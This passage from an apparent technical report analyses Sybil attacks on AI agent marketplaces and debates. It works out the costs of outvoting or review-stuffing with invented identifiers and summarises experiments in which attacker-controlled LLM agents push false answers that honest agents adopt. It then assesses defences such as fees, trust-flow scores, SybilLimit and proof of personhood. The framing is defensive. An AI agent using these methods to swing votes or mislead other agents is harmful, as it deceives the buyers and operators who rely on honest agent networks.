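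|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes a test that everyone takes at the same time | At least ⌊ρ⌋ for each faulty party |
| 2 | Passes a test that parties take at different times | Any number |
| 3 | Has q accepted identities vouch for it | Any number, if F ≥ q or the faulty parties together have the resources of q + F of the weakest parties |
| 4 | Has q accepted identities vouch for it, when honest parties test at different times | At least ⌊C/q⌋, even for one attacker with minimal resources |

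Lemma 1 holds because the test must be one that the weakest honest seller can pass. If that seller has a laptop with 8 processor cores, an attacker with 800 cores can do the work of a hundred such laptops and pass as a hundred sellers.

Testing sellers one after another is worse, because the attacker can use the same machine to solve one puzzle as B, the next as C, and so on indefinitely. Storage tests partly avoid this problem. The buyer's agent can give each identity a large block of unique data to keep, then repeatedly ask for random excerpts so that the space stays occupied. But honest sellers would also have to give up most of their storage.

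If the buyer's agent accepts any identity that five accepted identities vouch for, five colluding parties can get themselves accepted honestly, then vouch for as many invented sellers as they like. Fewer than five can do the same if they have enough resources to pass the test five times between them. Two attackers always have enough if their combined resources equal those of seven laptops. This is the figure q + F, where q is the five identities needed to vouch and F is the two attackers. It allows for waste, because each attacker may have some capacity left over that is too small for another identity.

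Lemma 4 shows that even an attacker with one laptop can create multiple identities if the honest parties don't coordinate when they test them. With 100 honest parties and five vouchers required, the attacker divides the honest parties into 20 groups of five. It passes the first group's tests as B, the second group's tests later as C, and so on. Each of its 20 identities then has five honest vouchers, so the buyer's agent accepts them all. If each faulty party can have 20 identities, a system that can tolerate a third of its identities being faulty can tolerate only one faulty party in 60.

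Testing can therefore work only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all the identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. He doesn't prove this, but it is hard to disagree with. Lemma 2 also depends on resources becoming free again after a test, which isn't true of money, because an operator that pays a fee as B can't spend the same money as C.

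Douceur also warns that some systems rely on an authority without acknowledging it. One of his examples is SFS, whose self-certifying file names include a domain name, so any protection it has against Sybil attacks comes from the organisations that assign domains.

### Do the assumptions hold for AI agents?

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, classifies deployments by how much governance the agents share. Within one company, an administrator can decide which agents get identifiers, so Douceur's argument doesn't apply. Companies that share a platform can agree on someone to admit members. The argument applies fully in what Reid and colleagues call open environments, where agents use public infrastructure and have no central governing authority.

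Agents are especially unlikely to have equal resources in such environments. An honest agent may run on a phone, while an attacker can rent a thousand servers just long enough to pass a test. Testing all agents at once is also impractical when some exist only for a single function call.

The assumption that an honest party has exactly one legitimate identity fits agents least well. An honest operator may run fifty copies of an agent for fifty customers and give each copy its own key, which is what an investigator would want. This does no harm as long as nobody mistakes the copies for fifty independent parties.

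The copies can also do real work. A person with fifty fake accounts has to write fifty people's messages or leave most of the accounts looking empty, but fifty copies of a language model can negotiate, answer questions and deliver finished work, each in a different style. All of them would pass AgentDID's readiness probe because they are working agents. Passing a test of competence takes computing power even when the identifier is free, but the attacker can use less of it by running one copy that answers for each identity in turn.

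### Outvoting a hundred honest agents

Suppose agents in a marketplace vote on whether to expel a seller, A, for fraud, with one vote per identifier. If a hundred honest agents vote to expel A, its operator needs 101 identifiers to outvote them, and can make them in about two milliseconds.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't help much. To have more than a fraction f of the votes against 100 honest agents, the operator needs more than

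100 × f/(1 − f)

identifiers. That means 201 identifiers for more than two thirds of the votes, and 901 for more than 90%. If the honest agents disagree, the operator needs far fewer. With 60 votes to expel A and 40 to keep it, 21 more are enough.

The marketplace could instead choose five identifiers at random to judge each dispute. If 900 of its 1,000 identifiers belong to A's operator, the operator will have a majority on the panel about 99% of the time. This kind of failure was Douceur's main concern. A system gives the same job to several parties so that one dishonest party can't spoil the result, but it may unknowingly choose the same party several times.

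### Praising oneself

Suppose A has 20 genuine reviews that average two stars out of five. To raise the average to 4.8, its operator needs s five-star reviews, where

(20 × 2 + 5s)/(20 + s) = 4.8.

An operator that needs 280 reviews makes 280 identifiers and has each post one review. Every review has a valid signature from a different key. The signatures show that each review came from the holder of its key, but not that 280 different customers wrote them.

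The new identifiers can also act as sellers and praise one another. If each of the 281 identifiers, including A, gives five stars to all the others, they exchange 78,680 reviews, and the 280 new sellers have perfect scores. A buyer's agent that compares prices from three of them may wrongly treat them as competitors.

A marketplace might accept reviews only from customers who have bought something. The operator could then have the identifiers buy from each other and would lose only the marketplace's fees. If the smallest order is $10 and the marketplace keeps 3%, the 280 reviews cost $84.

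Operators can also earn a good record honestly in low-priced work and then exploit it in higher-priced work. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that a single score covering all topics makes this abuse possible. For example, fifty agents could earn good reviews by summarising documents for a few cents each, then take deposits for chairs they never deliver.

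### Starting afresh

Suppose A takes $9,000 in deposits and ships nothing. The school publishes A's signed promises, which permanently link the fraud to A's identifier. A's operator then makes a new identifier and keeps selling as D. D's log contains no link to A, so D looks the same as an honest new seller.

Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, used a game to work out how much cooperation can survive when people can replace their identifiers for free. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but anyone can take a new one between rounds. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players, so a player stays for 1/α rounds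 on average.

If players had to keep their identifiers, they could refuse to cooperate with anyone who had cheated in the previous round, which would deter nearly all cheating. With free identifiers, a player can cheat, gain a payoff of 1, and return as a newcomer. In theory, everyone could deter this by threatening to stop cooperating forever after a single case of cheating, but cooperation would soon collapse because, in a large population, somebody will cheat by mistake or for the fun of causing trouble in almost every round.

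A more robust approach is to make newcomers pay dues. Established players cooperate with each other, and so do newcomers. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player cheats with probability p. To deter cheating between established players, returning as a newcomer has to cost at least as much as the cheat gained:

(1 − α) × p × [2(1 − α) + α] = 1

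The first factor is the chance that the player is still in the game next round. The bracket covers two cases. With probability 1 − α, the returning player meets an established player and, if cheated, loses 2 because it gets −1 instead of 1. With probability α, it meets another newcomer and loses the extra 1 that an established player could have gained by cheating. The bracket simplifies to 2 − α, so p = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]. This ignores mistakes and assumes a large population.

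The formulas give these results:

| Average stay | Chance that an established player cheats a newcomer | Newcomer's average payoff in the first round | Average payoff per round for all players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 51% | −0.005 | 0.995 |
| 10 rounds | 58% | −0.053 | 0.947 |
| 4 rounds | 76% | −0.143 | 0.857 |

Full cooperation would give every player a payoff of 1 per round. The overall loss is small if players stay for a long time, but most of it falls on newcomers, who do slightly worse in their first round than if they had stayed away. They then cheat later newcomers and recover, on average, half of what they lost in dues.

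Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does appreciably better in a large population with a small but persistent rate of mistakes. Newcomers therefore have to face some distrust, even if established players would rather trust them. The proof covers cases where fewer than 30% of players leave each round.

Real markets usually place milder burdens on newcomers. In Friedman and Resnick's example, eBay sellers wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. Among traders of Magic playing cards, the person without a reputation had to send their card first.

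The dues deter A's operator only if they exceed the $9,000 it made from the fraud. Suppose buyers' caution costs a new seller $300 on each order. If this lasts for 20 orders, starting again costs $6,000 and the fraud is still profitable, but if it lasts for 40, starting again costs $12,000, which is more than the fraud made. An honest new seller also loses the $12,000, because buyers can't tell it from A's operator.

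Short-lived agents are in the worst position, because an agent that exists for one task takes a newcomer's losses and never recovers them. If players stayed for less than about 2.6 rounds on average, p would have to be greater than 1, so even cheating every newcomer wouldn't be enough of a deterrent. (This extrapolates the formula beyond the cases that Friedman and Resnick's proof covers.) Such agents would do better to trade under the name of a lasting parent or operator, which favours companies that are already well known.

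The game also leaves out two ways to cheat that are possible in a real agent market. Players meet at random and use one identifier at a time, so they can't build up a record by dealing with themselves. In a real market, an operator with a thousand identifiers can have them trade with each other until they look established, then cheat with one of them. Cheating also gains the same amount every time in the game, whereas a real seller can behave well on fifty small orders and cheat on a large one.

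### Moltbook's 1.5 million accounts

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in January 2026, partly because it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, an account by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that only about 17,000 people owned those agents. Fortune (2026) and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* both attribute their figures to Wiz.

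Wiz's researchers found that anyone could read and edit Moltbook's database, and reported the problem on 31 January. The database listed 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook set no limit on how quickly someone could register agents, so a short program could create millions. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person posting through a script.

This is good evidence that the number of accounts was a poor guide to the number of independent participants. It is not evidence of a Sybil attack, because a person can have honest reasons to run 88 agents, and Wiz doesn't show that anyone used extra accounts to swing a vote. The figure of 88 is also an average, so most owners may have had one agent while a few had hundreds of thousands. Moltbook issued tokens for claiming ownership of an agent, so some agents may have had no recorded owner.

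Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio alone doesn't support this, since it doesn't show how many accounts were active or who wrote their posts.

Moltbook kept its accounts in one central database and still had 88 agents per owner, which shows that a central registry doesn't prevent Sybil attacks unless it limits who can register. Self-certifying identifiers wouldn't have lowered that number, but they would have helped against impersonation. The exposed database contained the agents' access tokens, and anyone who copied a token could post as that agent. If Moltbook had stored only public keys and required signed posts, a copy of the database wouldn't have let anyone sign as an agent.

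### How a few agents sway a debate

Counting accounts doesn't show whether the extra ones influence other agents. Experiments on multi-agent debate provide some evidence. Several language models discuss a question, and the researchers instruct some of them to argue for a wrong answer. Most of these experiments model an attacker who takes over existing participants, as in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), where the attacker controls one of three seats. A Sybil attacker would instead add new participants and leave the honest ones in place.

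Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, come closer to a Sybil attack. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them repeated the same false answer. The attackers could only post messages. After each round, the researchers privately asked every honest agent for its answer. They used six models and three sets of questions, with these average results:

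| Attackers among the ten agents | Honest agents that ended with the false answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 44.8% |
| 3 | 60.5% |

The first attacker, a persistent liar, added 44 percentage points, and the next two together added 16. Limiting each party to one identity would therefore have prevented only a small part of the damage.

Adding more honest agents didn't help much either. When Huang and colleagues paired one attacker with a single honest agent, that agent adopted the false answer 45.6% of the time. On the same questions, the rate in groups of ten was 39.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The attack was also more successful than the discussion suggested. With three attackers, honest agents held the false answer in 51.6% of turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%.

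These rates probably overstate the danger to a well-designed system. None of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026, and the researchers did not warn the honest agents about attackers or ask them to verify claims. With one attacker, results ranged from 19% to 74%, depending on the model and the set of questions.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) found much more resistance. Three of five agents were compromised and colluded on a wrong answer. An orchestrator read the agents' arguments and chose the final answer, whereas a simple vote count would have let the three win every time. The attack made the final answer wrong in only 28.30% of the tasks that the system otherwise got right. Just 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

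The two experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell what caused the gap. Liu and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, and their agents could consult documents and use tools, while Huang and colleagues' agents heard the same claim for 16 rounds. But Liu and colleagues' result suggests that a system is safer if it weighs arguments and evidence than if it counts identifiers.

A more persuasive attacker can still do a lot of harm. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), a compromised insider cut the accuracy of a debate from about 69% to 25%, and training the other agents against such attacks restored it to 69%. But training against persuasion wouldn't help in a vote where the attacker can add as many voters as it likes.

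Attackers may also be more convincing when they are in the majority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents were less likely to correct themselves when most of the group was wrong, even without an attacker. To create such a majority by taking over existing agents, an attacker has to compromise more than half of them, whereas inventing agents only requires more keys. Huang and colleagues kept the group at ten, so each attacker replaced an honest agent. In an open network with 100 honest agents, an attacker would need to add 43 identifiers to reach the same ratio of three attackers to seven honest agents. It is unknown whether models would respond the same way at that scale.

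In *MAD-Spear* (2025), the attacker takes over some of the agents in a debate and makes their messages appear to come from a larger number of agents. Signatures would stop this in a debate with a fixed list of participants, because the software could discard any message not signed with a listed key. In a debate that anyone can join, the attacker can make a key for each invented agent.

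## What limits Sybil attacks, and does it bring a registry back?

A marketplace can slow the mass production of identifiers by charging for admission. It might ask each seller for a fee, for a deposit that it returns if the seller behaves, or for the answer to a puzzle that takes an hour of computing. If admission costs c, a party with a budget of W can have ⌊W/c⌋ identifiers:

| Party and budget | Admission costs $50 | Admission costs $500 | Admission costs $5,000 |
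|---|---|---|---|
| Student, $100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Small seller, $6,000 | 120 | 12 | 1 |
| Large operator, $1 million | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

No single price lets a student and a large operator each buy exactly one identifier. Raising the price tenfold cuts the number the operator can buy to a tenth, but higher prices shut out the student before they limit the operator to one.

Deposits cost an attacker less than they appear to, because the attacker gets them back. An operator who wants to outvote 100 honest agents needs 101 identifiers, which ties up $50,500 at $500 each. If the operator could otherwise earn 5% a year on that money, tying it up for a one-month vote costs about $210. A $500 fee per identifier would cost the operator the full $50,500, but every honest seller would also lose $500. Puzzles cost the attacker even less than deposits. If an hour on a rented processor core costs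 five cents, 101 one-hour puzzles cost $5.05.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* relies on blockchain registration fees to limit Sybil attacks, and calls mass registration "prohibitively expensive" without giving figures. Xu and colleagues estimated $0.88 per registration for AgentDID. At that price, registering the 280 invented reviewers who raised A's rating to 4.8 stars would cost about $246.

A system can also make votes proportional to deposits instead of counting identifiers. An operator who deposits $50,500 then has the same power with one identifier as with 101, so splitting up gains nothing. Many blockchains use this method, called proof of stake, to choose who adds the next entries. But it gives the richest party the most votes, which seems a poor way to decide whether A cheated a school.

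Deposits are more useful for deterring fraud than for protecting votes. A made $9,000 by taking down payments for chairs it never shipped. If the marketplace can prove half of such frauds and confiscate the seller's deposit, a deposit above $18,000 makes the fraud unprofitable on average. But somebody has to decide whether A shipped the chairs, and buyers and sellers must trust that judge. Duplicity in a KERI log is one of the few offences that need no judge, because two conflicting signed events are proof. A program could confiscate a deposit on that evidence alone, though it would also punish an honest seller whose keys a thief had used.

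### Scores that start from somebody

A trust graph records who trusts whom, and how much. Many reputation systems calculate a score for each identifier from such a graph.

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric measure of this kind can be Sybil-proof. A measure is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so relabelling the identifiers doesn't change any scores. It is Sybil-proof if no party can improve its score by adding identifiers.

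A copying attack shows why symmetric measures can't prevent Sybil attacks. Suppose A ranks tenth among 1,000 sellers. Its operator invents 1,000 identifiers and has them rate each other exactly as the real sellers do. The graph now has two identical halves, and a symmetric measure scores them the same. A's operator therefore controls an identifier that ties with the real top seller. PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by their links, is symmetric in its basic form.

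An attacker can't copy the buyer, however, so a score can start from there. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which measures based on paths or flows from a starting point are Sybil-proof. Think of trust as water in pipes:

1. The buyer's agent sends up to 5 units of trust to the school and 3 to the hospital.
2. The school passes on up to 2 units to A, and the hospital up to 1.
3. At most 3 units can reach A, so A's score is 3.

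A's operator can add a thousand identifiers and connect them with pipes of any size. But everything that reaches them must still come through the two pipes from the school and the hospital, so none of them can score more than 3.

But all thousand of them can score 3 if the buyer's agent calculates each score separately. The measure stops A from looking better than it is, but A can still pass as a thousand decent sellers. A vote needs a stricter rule. The vote counter can send out a fixed amount of trust once and count only the votes that a unit of it reaches, so A's whole group gets at most three votes.

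This approach needs no registry as long as each buyer starts from itself. But two buyers can get different scores for A, and a buyer with no past dealings gets no scores. A marketplace that wants one public score has to choose the starting points for everyone, which makes it an authority on whom to trust.

### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008) are methods for a user in a social network to determine which other users to accept. They limit how many of an attacker's identities the user accepts for each attack link, but not how many the attacker creates. An attack link is a link between an honest user and one of the attacker's identities.

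In SybilGuard, each user assigns every incoming link a fixed outgoing link, chosen at random, and routes through that user follow these assignments. One user accepts another if their routes through the network intersect. Honest users' routes usually do if the honest part of the network is well connected. An invented identity's route has to enter the honest part through an attack link. All routes that enter by the same link follow the same path from there, so a thousand invented identities behind one link gain an attacker little more than a single one would. SybilLimit replaces the long routes with many short ones, which are less likely to pass over an attack link.

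With n honest users, SybilGuard accepts on the order of √n log n invented identities for each attack link, and SybilLimit on the order of log n. In simulations of a social network with a million honest users, that came to about 2,000 and 10 respectively. The totals grow with the number of attack links:

| Attack links | Invented identities SybilGuard accepts | Invented identities SybilLimit accepts |
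|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 200,000 | About 1,000 |
| 10,000 | About 20 million | About 100,000 |
| 50,000 | No limit | About 500,000 |

SybilLimit's guarantee also runs out, at around 100,000 attack links.

These limits are useful only if attack links are hard to get. On Renren, a Chinese social network, researchers found many fake accounts that had hardly any links to each other and many to real users. If an attacker has several links for each fake account, a limit of ten accounts per link doesn't exclude any of them. Schemes like these look for a tightly knit community around the starting point, so they may also reject a community of honest users that has few links to it.

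AI agents fit the assumptions less well than people do. They have no established social network, and an attacker can freely form links with any agent that accepts contacts automatically. Links based on past trade would be harder to get, because fake identities can trade with each other but need real customers to link to the honest part of the network. Even so, an operator could get 1,000 attack links for $1,000 by making 1,000 honest sales at a loss of $1 each. At SybilLimit's rate, those links would support about 10,000 fake identities.

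### Two reputation systems for agents

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, adapt PageRank to AI agents. Their algorithm, AgentRank-UC, calculates one score from how often other agents call an agent, and another from how well those calls go. It then multiplies the two, with adjustable weights. The usage scores x solve the equation

x = αPᵀx + (1 − α)v.

P records what share of each agent's calls goes to each other agent. The baseline v gives every agent some score, so that newcomers are visible, and α sets how much the calls count relative to the baseline.

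Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that a group S of colluding agents has a total usage score between (1 − α)v_S and α + (1 − α)v_S, where v_S is the group's share of the baseline. If α is 0.85, a common value for PageRank, and every identifier gets an equal baseline, ten colluding identifiers among 100 can have between 1.5% and 86.5% of the total. If their operator adds identifiers until it has 810 out of 900, the range becomes 13.5% to 98.5%. The upper limit was already loose, and the operator now gets at least 13.5% even with no customers. The paper suggests giving verified agents a larger baseline, which would help but would require someone to verify them.

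The combined score should be harder to inflate, because calls within the group don't improve anyone's work. Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove only that the group's share stays below 100%, and they assume collusion leaves the competence data unchanged. Their formula makes this doubtful. It multiplies each competence rating by the number of calls, then rescales each caller's ratings to add up to 1. An invented agent that calls only other invented agents therefore passes all its weight to them, however bad their work is.

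In the AgentRank-UC simulation, five to ten colluding agents of mediocre ability kept calling each other. Averaged over three types of task, the group ended with 16% of the total score when only usage counted, 8% when only competence counted and 12% under AgentRank-UC, which combines the two. AgentRank-UC was therefore harder to manipulate than usage alone but easier than competence alone. The group stayed the same size and didn't lie about results, so the experiment didn't test the attacks that free identifiers make easy. Users also have to trust the marketplace's indexer, which collects the reports, audits 1% to 5% of the links between agents and publishes the ranking.

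*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) limits newcomers' influence more directly. In its protocol, agents vote on what to include in a shared knowledge base, and an agent's vote gains weight as its record improves. A new identity has a small fixed weight, w_min. Johnson gives a lemma that m extra identities in a Sybil attack add influence on the order of m × w_min at most. To gain more, each identity would have to do work that honest reviewers accept, or earn trust that leads back to agents endorsed by an administrator. Johnson argues for this informally, drawing on Cheng and Friedman's result.

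The limit applies to each identity, not to the party behind it. If an established agent's vote has weight 1 and a newcomer's has weight 0.01, then 10,001 newcomers outweigh 100 established agents. A single processor core can make that many KERI identifiers in about a fifth of a second. Johnson acknowledges that an attacker can create thousands of agents at almost no cost and that a waiting period is a weak barrier to a patient attacker. The proposed remedies are limits on how fast anyone can create identities, registration costs for operators, and monitoring for suspicious behaviour.

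Elsewhere in the protocol, newcomers can't review, which would leave them with no voting power. An attacker would then have to get its identities promoted. Writing good contributions under 10,000 names would be tedious for a person, but a language model could do it easily.

Johnson's simulation used a closed population of 100 agents, so it didn't include a Sybil attack. It does support weighting votes by past record when the number of bad voters is fixed. Compared with equal votes, weighting raised the share of accepted items that were good by 3.2 percentage points when there was a moderate number of bad voters, and by 6.9 points when there were more.

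### Anchors in the outside world

The other approach ties each identifier to something that is hard to duplicate and that somebody has checked:

| Anchor | What it limits | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Security chip | Identities per device | Chip maker and registrar |
| Verified owner | Owners, if someone verifies them | Whoever verifies the owner |
| Legal-entity credential | Identities per registered company | Company registers and approved issuers |
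| Proof of personhood | Identities per human being | Whoever tests for uniqueness |

#### Devices

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes limiting each device to one agent identity per namespace, a section of the registry with its own operator. Many computers contain a security chip with a key that is certified by the manufacturer and designed so that it can't be extracted. The agent proves that it can use this key. The registrar hashes the public half to get a fingerprint of the device, then checks an index to see whether the device has ever been linked to another identity. The link is permanent, so retiring an identity doesn't free the device for another one.

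Drake argues that this makes large-scale fraud economically infeasible, since a thousand identities need a thousand devices. But a device is another kind of admission fee. If a suitable USB security key costs $50, the 101 identities needed to outvote 100 honest agents cost $5,050. A company with 10,000 servers may already own 10,000 chips. The permanent link makes starting afresh after a fraud more expensive, but $50 is little compared with $9,000.

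Many agents run on virtual machines, where the security chip is simulated in software. Drake gives these a lower rating, because whoever runs the host can create as many simulated chips as they like. Agents without a hardware key can also join, at the lowest rating. The draft suggests an initial limit of 20 registrations an hour from each internet address. At that rate, one address could register A's 280 reviewers in 14 hours.

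Users have to trust the chip makers, the registrars and whoever runs the index. Drake acknowledges that the index and the list of accepted manufacturers are "necessarily singular" within the shared namespace. Organisations can run separate namespaces under their own domain names, but a device can then have one identity in each. The services that rely on these identities can't see the fingerprints, so they depend on the central authority to notice duplicates. As of the May 2026 draft, the shared namespace was not yet operating, and the implementation by Drake's company had just over 20 test identities.

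#### Owners

The framework in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* links every agent to a human owner's identifier. A marketplace could then give each owner one vote, however many agents the owner runs. On Moltbook, 1.5 million accounts would have had about 17,000 votes in total.

Linking agents to their owners limits Sybil attacks only if one owner can't pose as many. The framework lets people use identifiers they already have, such as an email address or a simple DID, and an operator can create a thousand of those. The paper has a theorem called "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", but the proof covers only impersonation, in which an attacker poses as an agent that somebody else registered. According to a remark in the paper, resistance to mass creation is a separate property that depends on registration fees. But under the paper's threat model, attackers can register valid DIDs at negligible cost,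 which is hard to reconcile with prohibitively high fees.

#### Companies

GLEIF's vLEI credentials identify companies much more firmly. A vLEI is a digital version of the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to identify organisations. GLEIF's KERI identifier is the root of the chain, and GLEIF approves issuers, which check a company's details and give it a credential. The company can then authorise people or agents to act for it. A buyer's agent can follow the chain from A's signature back to GLEIF and check every step by calculation.

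KERI removes the need for a registry of keys in this system, but someone still has to decide which companies exist. Every chain of credentials ends at GLEIF. A buyer that relies on vLEIs has to trust GLEIF, the issuers it approves and the official company registers those issuers consult.

If forming a company and obtaining a vLEI costs $500, the operator behind A, B and C could have three genuine companies with valid credentials for $1,500. The public data on legal entities can include each company's parent, so the buyer's agent might discover that all three belong to one group. But the data covers only parents that combine their subsidiaries' accounts with their own, so if one person owns the three companies directly, the records needn't name that person. The credentials would still give a buyer seeking a refund a company to sue.

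#### People

Proof of personhood aims to give each person one credential, ideally without recording who they are. World, formerly Worldcoin, photographs people's irises with a special camera, turns each image into a code, and compares that code with the codes of everyone already enrolled. Other schemes rely on government documents or on people vouching for each other.

Every newcomer must be compared with everyone already enrolled, so the chance of a false match grows with the number of members. If two different people's codes match by chance once in 10¹² comparisons, a newcomer to a system with a billion members has about a 0.1% chance of a false match. Among the next million newcomers, the system would wrongly turn away about a thousand.

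A less technical idea is to hold simultaneous gatherings in many places and give everyone present one token. Douceur showed that tests of computing power fail when parties have unequal resources or take the tests at different times. Gatherings avoid both problems because a person can be in only one place at a time. But organisers could still hand out extra tokens, and few people would attend regularly just to get their shopping agent a vote.

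If one person runs fifty agents, a proof-of-personhood credential shows only that the same person runs all of them. This is enough to stop them from casting fifty votes, but it doesn't identify the individual agents.

### Are several competing issuers a registry?

Five competing issuers of personhood credentials are not a central registry in the strict sense. An agent's identifier still comes from its key, the agent can change keys without asking any issuer, and a person refused by one issuer can try another.

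Competition between issuers weakens the defence, though. If the five issuers don't compare their lists, one person can get a credential from each and appear as five people. Honest people have little reason to collect more than one, so 21 attackers with five credentials each could outvote 100 of them. A dishonest issuer is worse, because it can invent any number of people. A service that accepts all five issuers is only as safe as the worst one, much as the web's security depends on its weakest certificate authority.

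If the issuers share one list of everybody they have enrolled, they close the first gap but recreate the central index. A service could also accept only one issuer, which would then be the registry for that service, although another service might choose a different issuer.

There is another option, which follows the same arithmetic as KERI's witnesses. A service could accept k issuers, require credentials from q of them for each account, and never accept the same credential twice. Suppose that F issuers are corrupt and hand out credentials freely, while each honest issuer gives a person only one. A person then needs q − F honest credentials for each account and can get k − F in total, which allows

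⌊(k − F)/(q − F)⌋ accounts.

This equals one if q is greater than (k + F)/2. Keeping q no greater than k − F also prevents corrupt issuers from blocking honest people by refusing to serve them. With five issuers, one of them corrupt, the service should require four credentials. No single body then decides who counts as a person. People can gain slightly by pooling their credentials. Three people could make four accounts, for example, but not thousands.

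The burden falls on honest users, who have to prove to four separate organisations that they are unique. Few would do that to buy office chairs, though they might for something like a vote on how to run a network. None of the agent identity systems discussed so far requires anything like it.

A service that wants one account per person has to rely on somebody to judge whether two accounts belong to different people, because a key doesn't contain that information. The judgement doesn't have to come from a registry run by one organisation, and splitting it among several issuers limits how much damage any of them can do.

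### The conflict with privacy

A buyer might use a different identifier for every seller, so that sellers who share records can't link its purchases. An outsider can't tell fifty such identifiers from fifty invented customers. A lasting identifier that everyone can recognise makes invented customers easier to spot, but it also exposes the buyer's dealings.

Drake deliberately favours identification, arguing that the reasons for letting people use pseudonyms, such as dignity and free expression, don't apply to non-human actors. This argument is weak for agents that work for people, because if someone's agent books a clinic appointment, consults a lawyer and orders a political book under one identifier, the resulting record is about that person.

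Drake's draft also lets an agent prove how its key is protected without revealing its identifier. This protects privacy, but it can't prevent a Sybil attack, because one device could give the same anonymous proof a thousand times.

The conflict is narrower than it first appears. A person with fifty identifiers at fifty different shops harms nobody. The danger comes from fifty identifiers at one shop. A credential can therefore allow one pseudonym per service while preventing services from linking them. World's original protocol worked roughly like this:

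1. A person's software picks a large random secret, s, and sends the issuer its hash, H(s). The issuer checks that the person hasn't enrolled before and adds H(s) to a public list.
2. To join a marketplace called M, the software calculates the pseudonym H(s, M), a hash of the secret and the marketplace's name together.
3. The software makes a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a secret whose hash is on the list, and that the pseudonym comes from the same secret. The proof reveals neither the secret nor the entry on the list.
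4. The marketplace checks the proof and refuses the application if it has already seen that pseudonym.

If the person tries to join M again, the calculation gives the same pseudonym. At another marketplace, N, it gives H(s, N), which looks unrelated. The issuer can't link the two either, because it knows only H(s) and can't work out s.

The proved statement can include an agent's KERI identifier, which ties the pseudonym to a key that the agent can later replace. To let each person run several agents, the marketplace can include a number from 1 to 50 in the hash. Each person can then have at most fifty numbered pseudonyms there, and the marketplace can still require the unnumbered one for voting.

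#### Lending, sale and loss

The proof shows that somebody knows the secret, but that may not be the person who enrolled. In 2023, some people signed up with World and handed their accounts to buyers. If credentials rent for $5, an attacker can outvote 100 honest people by renting 101 for $505, and the defence is again an admission fee. The price would depend on what the people who most need the money would accept.

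An issuer can discourage people from lending credentials by having the same secret also unlock something valuable, such as a bank account, but a stolen secret then does more damage. A service can also repeat the face or iris check each time, but the person then has to be present, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. Lending is particularly hard to police with agents, because the service can't tell whether an agent using a person's credential works for that person or for a stranger who paid for it.

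Anyone who steals the secret s can also calculate H(s, M) for every marketplace and identify all the person's accounts, including old ones. If the person loses s, the issuer has to cancel the old entry and accept a new secret, which produces new pseudonyms everywhere. Someone banned for fraud could therefore claim to have lost the secret and rejoin under a new pseudonym. The issuer could limit replacements to one a year, but then someone who really lost a second secret within the year couldn't replace it.

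Two services can also undo the protection by agreeing to use the same name in the calculation, so the person's software has to check that the name belongs to the service it is contacting. Ordinary data can link accounts too. If a buyer has 200 chairs delivered to the same address under two pseudonyms, the sellers can tell that both belong to the same buyer.

Even when everything works, a ban applies to only one service. If A's operator cheats buyers at M, buyers at N can't discover it from the pseudonym. Services could share fraud reports only if something linked the pseudonyms, which the design prevents.

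### Work that doesn't depend on counting

Many dealings between agents don't require anyone to know how many parties there are. If the buyer's agent pays for the chairs after inspecting them, it doesn't matter whether A's operator has one identifier or a million. The buyer's agent only needs to know that the same key signed the offer and the invoice, which a self-certifying identifier can establish on its own.

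When a seller wants money first, the buyer's agent can limit its risk by splitting the order. Suppose A asks for a $9,000 deposit on 200 chairs. The buyer could instead order ten batches of 20, paying a $900 deposit on each batch only after the previous one arrives. A can then steal at most $900. If A's operator returns as D, the operator can steal another $900, so the buyer should also limit the total it risks on strangers.

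Even the three offers from A, B and C are less of a problem if the buyer's agent accepts the cheapest offer it can find, because extra offers from the same firm can't raise the lowest price. They cause harm if the agent treats two bad offers as evidence that the third is good, or if it stops looking after three quotes, because the invented sellers then take the places of real competitors. The agent can avoid both mistakes by setting a maximum price based on past purchases and searching until an offer meets it.

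Some work is much easier to check than to do. If an agent claims to have found the factors of a large number, the buyer can multiply them. If it claims to have proved a theorem, the buyer can run the proof through a checker such as Lean. The buyer needs only one honest agent with a right answer, so an attacker gains nothing by inventing a thousand agents that agree on a wrong one.

An attacker can still waste the checker's time. If each check takes a second, one computer needs about eleven and a half days to check a million bad submissions. The buyer can charge a small fee for each submission and refund it when the work is correct. Because the fee applies to each submission rather than each identity, using more identifiers doesn't reduce the total.
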